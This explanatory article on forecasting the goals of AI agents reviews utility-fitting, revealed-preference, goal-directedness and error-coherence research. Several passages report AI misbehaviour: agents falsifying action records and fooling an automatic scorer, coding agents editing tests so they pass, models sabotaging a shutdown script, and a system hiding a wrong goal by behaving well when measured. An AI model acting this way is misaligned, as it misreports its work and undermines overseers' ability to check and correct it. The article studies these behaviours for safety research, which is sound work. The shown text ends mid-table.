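The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which might suggest that they wanted to deceive the people in charge. But in the cases METR saw, their written reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the written reasoning reflects what drives the agent. OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning, so they have less incentive to disguise their motives in it. If a developer did penalise bad motives in the reasoning, their absence from it would be much weaker evidence that the agent didn't have them.

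METR lists several limitations. A small fraction of the activity was missing from the records, and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. They could not run the main model involved, so they couldn't test how it behaved in different circumstances. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other conditions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover both. Training history and controlled experiments therefore played little part in the judgement of motive for this incident, although both are usually easier to get for an AI system than for a person.

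## Fitting utility functions to the choices of AI systems

METR had to infer the objectives of OpenAI's agents from the records of a past incident. Researchers who can query a language model can instead ask it to choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times and look for a utility function that fits its answers. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that any behaviour is consistent with any objective if the planner is unrestricted, but here the researchers fix the choice rule in advance, so they may find that no utility function fits the answers.

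Suppose a programmer asks the coding agent which of two outcomes it would prefer, 20 times for each pair. The agent prefers a repaired fault to a request for help in 16 answers, and a request for help to an edited test in 16. In a random utility model with Gaussian errors of equal size, each result implies a gap in mean utility of 0.84 standard deviations. The gap between repairing and editing is then 1.68, so the agent should prefer the repair in about 95% of answers. If it prefers the repair only half the time, the model fits badly. If it usually prefers the edit, its preferences form a cycle, and no utility function can match all three majority preferences.

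### Five hundred outcomes and 23 language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, the largest of which were 2024 models such as GPT-4o. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. In each question, they asked the model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, repeated it with the options swapped, and combined the answers into a probability.

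The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection, fitted a mean utility and a variance to each outcome, and then asked mainly about pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons.

The test for cyclic preferences used sampled sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of them. The rate fell as models grew more capable and was below 1% for the largest. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their held-out choices.

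*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fit on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies, or lives saved among particular religions, nationalities or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. These figures are high, but accuracy counts easy pairs as much as hard ones. For example, almost any sensible ranking of the list of 500 outcomes puts a kayak above an asteroid strike.

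Mazeika and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, using lotteries. The gaps between fitted utilities come from how consistently a model chooses, and they may not apply to choices involving risk. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of −0.2, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.4. The researchers fitted the lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with this average. The error was smaller in more capable models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as with the winner of the 2028 US presidential election. For those lotteries, the correlation between the error and a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about −0.68. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the error, which could still be too large for forecasting.

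They also wrote 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely the values it gave the starting situations reflected how likely each was to end well. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The models therefore seem to have relied more on prior knowledge of the world than on the probabilities in the question.

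Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. If so, a forecaster can use one model's utilities as a prior for those of an untested model.

### Ten lives for one

The study's best-known result concerns exchange rates. For goods that come in quantities, such as lives saved in a given country, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln N + b,

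where N is the quantity, and a and b are constants for that good. They then calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

If both countries have the same a, such a rate equals exp(Δb / a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. A rate of ten to one therefore requires a Δb of 2.3 × a. If a is large, meaning that the model responds strongly to the number of lives, Δb must also be large. If a is only 0.1, a Δb of 0.23 is enough. If each utility has a standard deviation of 1, a model with that Δb would save one Japanese life over one American life in only 56% of answers. A model can therefore have an extreme exchange rate when it only slightly favors one country, if the number of lives has little effect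 on its choices.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had created the ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the 11 countries from the exchange-rate study. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. Khan and colleagues averaged these ratings and did not recompute the exchange rates, but a model that always answers "No preference" gives no sign of valuing lives unequally.

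GPT-4o may be indifferent, and the forced choice may have turned small accidents of wording into a ranking. Or its training may have taught it to answer that all lives are equal, while its forced choices still lean one way. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated the second explanation, noting that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. We can't tell from the neutral option which explanation is right. The format closer to an agent's work is better for predicting its choices. An agent that ranks requests for aid must place one country first, whereas a coding agent can often avoid a choice by asking for help.

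Mazeika and colleagues had already found signs of indifference in how models respond to the order of the options. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. They concluded that always answering "A", the first option, is a learned way to express indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the averaging helped the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better across a wide range of models.

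The car example supports their reading. The better fit is weaker evidence, because averaging would also improve the fit if a strong habit of picking the first option were hiding a weak preference.

An agent sees its options in a particular order, so a forecaster should add position bias back when predicting its choices. Suppose the coding agent picks "repair" 80% of the time when it comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second. The average, about 58%, would be a poor prediction in either case. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found large position biases in several of the 20 models they tested. Their choice model has a separate term for the bias, which a forecaster can remove to study preferences or keep to predict choices.

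### The same choice inside a task

In the original study, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation and labels, and placed questions after long software-engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. But in all these tests the model was still answering a question about its preferences, whereas an agent usually makes a choice as part of some other task.

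Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also asked them without a writing task. They used 50 outcomes and collected 122,500 answers from each model. The overall ranking was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

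The ratios between utilities varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that spread must be sampling error, because five estimates would differ even if the true ratio were the same in every context. But context had a much greater effect than rewording in a related test, where Llama 3.3 70B compared countries on traits such as culture and democracy. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons between conditions, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature.

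Some of the changes affect choices that safety researchers care about. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues did not separate changes in a model's own preferences from changes in what it thinks the reader expects. This distinction matters less for forecasting, because the choices change either way. Most researchers use the bare question, which is a practical problem because it was the second most unusual of the five contexts, after the Reddit post. Utilities fitted to it should still predict that a model prefers curing a disease to losing money. But they predict close decisions poorly, so the programmer should measure those inside a coding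 task.

Fitting a separate utility to every outcome can also hide another kind of inconsistency. Suppose the coding agent ranks repairing a fault that affects a hundred users above repairing one that affects everybody. This ranking makes little sense if the agent cares about users, but it creates no cycle, and the utility model fits it perfectly by giving the first outcome a higher number. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests for this with 100 "ladders" of statements that change step by step. Each step is compared with the same 30 other statements, and a coherent AI system should prefer higher steps more often. On this test, current systems were less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and their coherence depended more on whether they reasoned before answering than on their size.

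### Choosing under a budget

Economists can also test consistency without a model of random error. They give someone a budget, change the prices, and check whether any utility function could explain all the purchases.

For example, suppose the coding agent has ten credits to spend on search steps and test runs. At first a search step costs 1 credit and a test run costs 2, and the agent buys two steps and four runs. Later the prices are reversed, and it buys four steps and two runs.

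| Purchase | Cost at the first prices | Cost at the later prices |
|---|---|---|
| First: two steps, four runs | 10 | 8 |
| Later: four steps, two runs | 8 | 10 |

When the agent bought two steps and four runs the first time, it could have bought the later combination for 8 credits and spent the other 2 on something extra. If more is always better, it must prefer the first combination. By the same argument, the later purchase implies the opposite. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that involve a chain of several purchases. If the agent had instead bought two steps and six runs the second time, there would be no contradiction, because that combination would have cost 14 credits at the first prices, more than the 10 it had.

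A theorem published by the economist Sydney Afriat in 1967 explains why this test is useful. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states it as follows: purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if there is a single utility function, increasing with each good, that they maximise within every budget. An agent that passes could still have violated the axiom at other prices, but no further test of the same purchases can show that it wasn't maximising a utility function.

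The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. A comparison counts only if the alternative would have cost no more than a fraction e of the budget, and the index is the largest e that leaves no contradictions. In the example, each alternative cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. A fully consistent agent scores 1, but Andrews points out that an inconsistent agent can also score 1. If one of the alternatives in the example had cost exactly ten credits, the index would have been 1 despite the contradiction.

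Andrews reports that Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets in four areas (risk, time, sharing with others, and food) and found average consistency scores above 0.997 in each. This early result attracted attention because the scores were higher than those of human subjects in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. The test also used only two goods at a time and relatively few budgets, which makes contradictory choices less likely.

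Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on four later models. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points either between two accounts, one of which would be randomly chosen to pay out, or between itself and another participant. The exchange rates changed each round. The researchers repeated the sequence 100 times and compared the average scores with those from earlier human experiments.

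| Who chose | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People, range of averages | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

Compared with one human sample, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent in both areas, while Llama was less consistent in choices involving risk. The two smaller models also scored lower when the researchers put all 25 rounds in one prompt or made them choose from a list of allocations. More reasoning may improve consistency, as it did in *Incoherent Values?*. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the expected utility axioms, but substantially fewer when models used more reasoning tokens.

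A high score doesn't require much thought, however. An agent that always spends half its budget on each good scores 1, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. An agent that spends everything on search steps, whatever they cost, also scores 1. A model that scores higher than people is therefore more consistent than they are, but it could achieve this by following a simple rule.

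### One utility function for each role

Developers often give an agent a role in its instructions, and the evidence is mixed on how this affects the consistency of its choices. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found that roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with the axiom. Wang, Yao and colleagues assigned gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation, and found no significant effect on the efficiency index in any of 112 comparisons. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement, because an agent with one tiny violation fails the axiom but can still have an index of 0.99.

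In games about sharing, cooperation and risk, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that models made significantly different choices in different roles. A model can therefore have consistent preferences within each role but a different utility function for each.

Suppose, for example, that the agent made the first of the two purchases of search steps and test runs as a security engineer and the second as a release manager. Neither purchase contradicts anything within its own role, so each role scores 1, but together they score 0.8. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree. That is a fair test of the model, but the fitted utilities apply only to the role tested. If the deployed agent has different instructions, the programmer has to fit the utilities again.

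### From stated choices to work

Consistent answers are useful to a forecaster only if the utilities fitted to them also predict what the agent does. Mazeika and colleagues took a first step toward testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. These questions were hypothetical, so the results don't show whether the utilities predict actions with real consequences.

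Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made models carry out the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and again found that more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. With everything else equal, the fitted odds against choosing such a question were about six to one.

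Preferences like these could affect a forecast. A coding agent that avoids tedium might repair interesting faults but edit the test instead when the repair is long and repetitive. It would then seem to pursue working code (W) on some projects and easy passes (P) on others.

Fitted utilities have done badly at predicting how hard a model works at a task, as distinct from which task it chooses. Zhou and Ackerman had their seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models then judged which entry was better, without knowing which version each came from.

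The judges preferred the entry written for the favoured outcome in 51.2% of cases (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the favoured outcome made no detectable difference. Entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one, which shows that the models were capable of better work. The consequences of winning did have some effect, since entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

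An agent that maximised expected utility might also have ignored the prize. Extra effort, like further search, is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds its disutility. If a model thought that trying harder would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, a prize worth 2 units more would add only 0.02 units of expected utility. Zhou and Ackerman didn't measure what the models believed about their chances, so the rankings may still influence behaviour. But their result does show that a forecaster can't use utilities from a questionnaire to predict effort.

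The programmer can test the coding agent's fitted utilities on real work that wasn't used to fit them. If the agent's answers imply that it prefers repairing the code to editing the test 95% of the time, the programmer can give it projects with a writable test file and count how often it edits the test. A rate close to 5% would justify using the fitted utilities for similar projects in the same role. It would be little evidence about much longer jobs, because an agent that ranks outcomes consistently when asked may not keep to that ranking over hundreds of steps.

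## Consistent goals and inconsistent errors

If a coding agent ranks outcomes consistently when asked but departs from that ranking during a long job, assuming that it has an objective may not help predict its actions. A simple rule might predict them just as well, or they might be so erratic that no objective predicts them much better than chance.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an observer can take different stances towards the same system. In the physical stance, the observer predicts the system's behaviour from its mechanism. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as having beliefs and goals, and works out what it should do given those. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) note in *Agents and Devices* that people tend to find the physical stance more helpful for planets and the intentional stance more helpful for animals.

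On Dennett's account, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system, even a very simple one, when doing so helps us predict it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that researchers should not ignore thermostats when they study agency, even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack some important property. We can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 °C, but the rule "heat when the room is colder than 20 °C" predicts it equally well, so attributing the goal does not improve the prediction.

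### How much a goal improves prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given objective than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

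1. The observer picks a decision (which way the mouse moves) and something the mouse might be trying to affect (whether it gets the cheese), and writes down a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, the observer finds the most random policy with that average. These are the Boltzmann policies, one for each value of β.
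3. The observer picks the β that best predicts the mouse. At β = ln 2, or about 0.69, the model goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log score is −0.50.
4. The observer subtracts the score for random guessing, which is −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its log score is 0 and its goal-directedness is 0.69 nats. Doubling the utilities changes neither result, because the best β halves.

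The highest possible score is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions. Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, so two agents should be compared only on the same task. For one decision with three actions, the maximum is 1.10 nats. On the ten invented runs of the coding agent (seven repairs, two edits and one request for help), the goal of working code (W) scores 0.20 nats and the goal of easy passes (P) scores 0.08. Assuming that the agent pursues W therefore helps explain its behaviour, but leaves most of it unexplained.

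An agent can also get a high score by working against the objective. An agent that always asks for help gets the full 1.10 under P, because asking is the worst action under P and an infinitely negative β predicts it exactly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently doing the worst thing is no more likely to be an accident than consistently doing the best. They suggest making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance, and a programmer who wants to know what an agent is trying to achieve should do so.

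### When the objective is unknown

An observer often has no single objective in mind. For example, someone might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every utility function in some class and keep the highest. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three possibilities to try: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or is indifferent.

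The result depends on how broad the class of utility functions is. If the programmer can assign any utility to each of the coding agent's three actions, some assignment reproduces the ten runs exactly and raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30. If the class includes an objective that rewards whatever the agent does, as in Mindermann and Armstrong's examples, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, so the score carries no information. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

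They recommend defining utility over things other than actions, such as the resulting state of the world, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Leaving out the actions doesn't help in the failing-test example, however, because each of the three actions produces a different result, so a utility function over results can fit the behaviour as freely as one over actions. The programmer needs situations in which the agent has to act differently to get the same result, such as one where the test file is read-only.

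Even with a sensible class, the best-fitting objective can be too narrow. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a grid where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding a cliff and allowing for wind. They enlarged the goal from one square to a strip and computed the best policy for each size. The score for the true objective fell as the goal grew, because a larger goal is easier to reach by accident. The score for the best-fitting objective stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. Similarly, a coding agent that pursues P but always passes by deleting the same line may look as though its goal is to delete that line.

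An agent can also seem to have as its goal something that is only a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects some target only through an intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. If the coding agent can affect its users' satisfaction only through whether the program works, its score for working code is at least as high as its score for satisfied users. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without waiting to see it achieved, but can't tell from this which of the two the agent ultimately wants.

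### Agents and devices

MEG compares an objective with random guessing, which is easy to beat. Orseau and colleagues compare it with a stronger alternative, a device that maps inputs directly to outputs. They describe a system either as such a device or as an agent that optimises some function, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the agents in this test take their best action except for an occasional random one, and simpler objectives have a higher prior probability.

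Such a test can favour an objective over a mechanical rule only when the objective correctly predicts different actions in different situations. Suppose the programmer watches the coding agent once in each of ten kinds of project, with three possible actions each time. A device with a separate rule for each kind of project could behave in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. If the programmer considers all of these equally likely, and the agent does exactly what a perfect maximiser of P would do in all ten, the evidence favours P over such a device by 59,049 to 1. But if P requires editing the test every time, the device "always edit" predicts the runs just as well and has a very short description.

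Orseau and colleagues illustrated their method with the paths of an object in a toy grid world. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that was easier to compute. They compare how likely a policy is to be drawn from near-optimal policies for random reward functions with how likely it is to be drawn from all possible policies, and train a classifier to estimate the ratio. They also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B with feedback on either one token in each text or all of them. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to distinguish the two kinds, even on a new dataset. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as an analogue of a distant goal, but the experiment only shows that the classifier can detect how a model was trained, because nobody had checked independently that the models with sparse feedback were more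 goal-directed.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether this kind of test can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, because the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. A forecaster doesn't need a strict boundary, since the test still shows which description predicts better.

### Is the goal only in the observer's model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern odd cases. In a grid with no cheese, no strategy for getting cheese is better than wandering at random, so a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one that doesn't. The same is true if the grid instead has a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

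If all the mouse's options have the same utility, MEG is zero. This is the right answer for prediction, because assuming that the mouse wants cheese doesn't help predict where it will go when it can't affect whether it gets any. To find out what the mouse wants, the observer has to put some cheese in the grid.

A harder objection is about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or relief from hunger. Offering it other foods can help tell some of these apart, but there are always further distinctions, and each experiment can settle only those the observer has thought of. A forecaster can stop once the remaining descriptions imply the same behavior in the situations that matter, but this doesn't show that one of them is the mouse's real goal.

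Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a measure of goals shouldn't depend on ability. Suppose the coding agent pursues W, can search for only five steps, and always asks for help because the fault is ten steps away. Its goal-directedness towards W is zero, since its average utility is the same as if it chose at random. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a possible remedy from Everitt and colleagues (2025), who measure a system's abilities in controlled conditions and then compare its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities. By that standard, the agent behaves exactly as expected if it pursues W.

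They have a stronger case when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large as the number of possible decisions grows. (Models of games, which the next section covers, deal with this by making further assumptions.)

Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for such a method to work. But goals are especially hard to detect from raw weights, because reordering a network's internal units changes its list of weights without changing what it does.

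Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can still be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear. The score depends on which variables and objectives the observer includes. But once the observer has chosen them, the agent's next choices can still prove the predictions wrong, which makes the measure objective enough for forecasting.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An agent that usually does what its developers intend may still fail in two quite different ways. It may consistently do the same wrong thing, or do something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each there is in the errors of language models. They ran a model many times on the same question and divided its average error into two parts:

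error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average response and the correct one, and variance measures how widely individual responses scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error.

Two systems can each fail half the time but differ in bias and variance. Suppose a pass is scored as 1 and a failure as 0. One system always passes the same half of the questions and always fails the rest. On each question it fails, its average score is 0, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0. The other system has an even chance of passing each question. Its average score on each question is 0.5, so its squared bias is 0.25. Every run is 0.5 away from that average, so its variance is also 0.25.

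| | Always fails the same half | Even chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared bias | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.5 |

More generally, if a system fails every question with probability q, its squared bias is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is 1 − q. A system that fails one run in a thousand scores 0.999, while one that fails nine runs in ten scores 0.1. The score describes the errors a system makes, but doesn't measure how many it makes or how erratic it is overall. The online critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) makes this point with a model that has a tiny variance and a bias a thousand times smaller, which would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it would hardly ever make a mistake.

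The level also depends on the formula. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on KL divergence, which counts a completely wrong answer as a very large error. A model that gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer otherwise would score about 0.95 with that formula instead of 0.5. They report similar trends under squared error, so the trends are more informative than the levels.

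### What Hägele and colleagues found

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models' tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about topics such as being switched off. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples for each question.

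The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer and on software repairs that took more actions. These tend to be the harder tasks, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Runs longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though both groups were about equally accurate.

This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a long chain of reasoning from any model can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can. A model may also reason for longer because it is already lost. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone isn't the cause. The programmer can therefore treat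 an unusually long run as a warning that the agent might do something different next time, but giving it a smaller reasoning budget may not help.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become more incoherent, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show this increase in incoherence on hard questions.

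Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster. The networks seem to have learned the goal before they learned to reach it reliably. The experiment is clean but very different from a coding agent's work, since the researchers gave the networks a single well-defined goal and showed them every correct step.

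Averaging several attempts reduced inconsistency but not bias. The researchers took 320 samples per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size. For the system with an even chance on every question, averaging four attempts would reduce variance from 0.25 to about 0.06 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. A programmer can do something similar by running the coding agent on four copies of a project and comparing the repairs. This isn't possible with actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

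### From these errors to future systems

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes well beyond what they measured.

Bias is the distance from the intended answer, and an agent can have a large bias without a wrong goal. The agent that always runs out of search steps and asks for help fails in the same way every time, so its error-incoherence is 0, although it pursues W throughout. An agent can also have high variance while pursuing a stable wrong goal. Suppose the coding agent pursues P and searches the code briefly in a random order. If it finds an easy repair, it makes it. Otherwise it edits the test. If each happens half the time, its error-incoherence is 0.5, the same as for a system that passes or fails by chance,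 even though it pursues P in every run. In some situations the best policy is random, as in a game where a predictable player would lose. A commenter on the first critique points out that optimal play would then count as highly incoherent.

Another objection in the critique is that the paper in effect assumes that no AI system hides a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that such a system would clearly count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want. That is true when the system acts on its goal. But if it behaves well whenever anyone is measuring it, the measured errors will include none caused by the goal, and could all be inconsistent.

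Sohl-Dickstein accepted that parts of the blog post announcing the work were sloppy, and revised it to say that the measure covers only the relative contribution of variance to error. He still defends the wider argument. He thinks the relation between size and error-incoherence is complex, the relation with length is extremely robust, and measured trends are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments. Measured trends have often held over large increases in scale, but that is a reason to trust this trend only if future systems fail for the same reasons as the measured ones. The models in the study date from 2025, and current agents work on much longer tasks.

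Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted fairly well. They say that if developers train a model on a badly specified objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate its errors as the model gets better at pursuing that objective. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests it can edit has such an objective. METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face mainly wanted to understand the scorer. That would be a failure of this kind, because many runs shared an aim that nobody intended.

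### Ambiguity, indifference and contradiction

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that a coherent agent can give different answers from run to run because a question is ambiguous or because it doesn't care which answer it gives. They cite an experiment in which language models often sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a set of problems, which looked like self-preservation. Most of this resistance disappeared when other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Similarly, a coding agent told to "make the tests pass" might edit a test in some runs and not in others because the instruction can be read either way.

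To exclude these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with either high stakes or obviously desirable answers. They asked each model every question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into positions that no agent could sincerely hold together. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, and individual models gave a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

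The results were much worse for models that safety researchers train on a narrow set of bad examples to study misalignment. When asked to describe itself, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers. Another version, which earlier researchers had reported as adopting the persona of Adolf Hitler, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. A high rate of bad answers from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it has a stable bad goal. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in the models Graham and colleagues tried it on, though they ran only a few such trials.

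Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so the good results for leading models don't prove that those models are coherent. The models also answered short questions without tools, so the test doesn't show how coherent they are over a long task. But Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend from error-incoherence.

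### Steadier preferences and less consistent errors

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more consistent preferences. This is compatible with the finding that larger models' errors are sometimes more incoherent, partly because error-incoherence is a ratio, variance divided by the sum of squared bias and variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.10. The larger model is more consistent overall because its variance is a third as large, but its error-incoherence is 0.67 rather than 0.50 because its squared bias is only a sixth as large.

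The tasks also differ in length. A model can answer a question about its preferences with a single letter, but small errors can build up over a long job. If an agent has a 98% chance of staying on course at each step and never corrects itself, its chance of still being on course is 90% after five steps but only 13% after a hundred. It could therefore say it prefers working code every time anyone asks and still fail to produce it in most long projects. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models' errors were more consistent on easy MMLU questions, where the models reasoned least, so the two studies' results agree in that case.

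The evidence for steady preferences also has limits. Graham and colleagues cite Ajayi and colleagues (2026), who took options that models found attractive and improved the quality that made them attractive. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer the improved A to B, but models at every level of capability often did not.

A forecaster can therefore combine a fairly stable objective with errors that become more common as the task gets longer, and should check whether the errors themselves serve another objective. Suppose two coding agents each fail to repair the code in half of their runs, so both have an error-incoherence of 0.5. When the first agent fails, it always edits the test, by either deleting a line or changing the expected value. When the second fails, it edits the test half the time and asks for help the other half. If the programmer looks only at the failures and treats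 editing and asking as the two options, the first agent's goal-directedness towards P is 0.69 nats and the second's is zero. The programmer should expect the first agent to keep finding ways to get an easy pass, while running the agent several times and comparing the results would make more sense for the second.

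## Predicting AI agents in games

Suppose a second AI agent reviews the coding agent's changes. If the coding agent pursues easy passes (P), it gains from editing the test only if the reviewer skips its check, and checking is worthwhile only if the coding agent might have edited the test. Each agent's best action depends on what the other does, so the programmer has to model both agents and what each expects the other to do. Both agents may also make mistakes.

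### The agent and its reviewer

In each cell below, the first number is the agent's utility and the second is the reviewer's.

| | Reviewer skips the check | Reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
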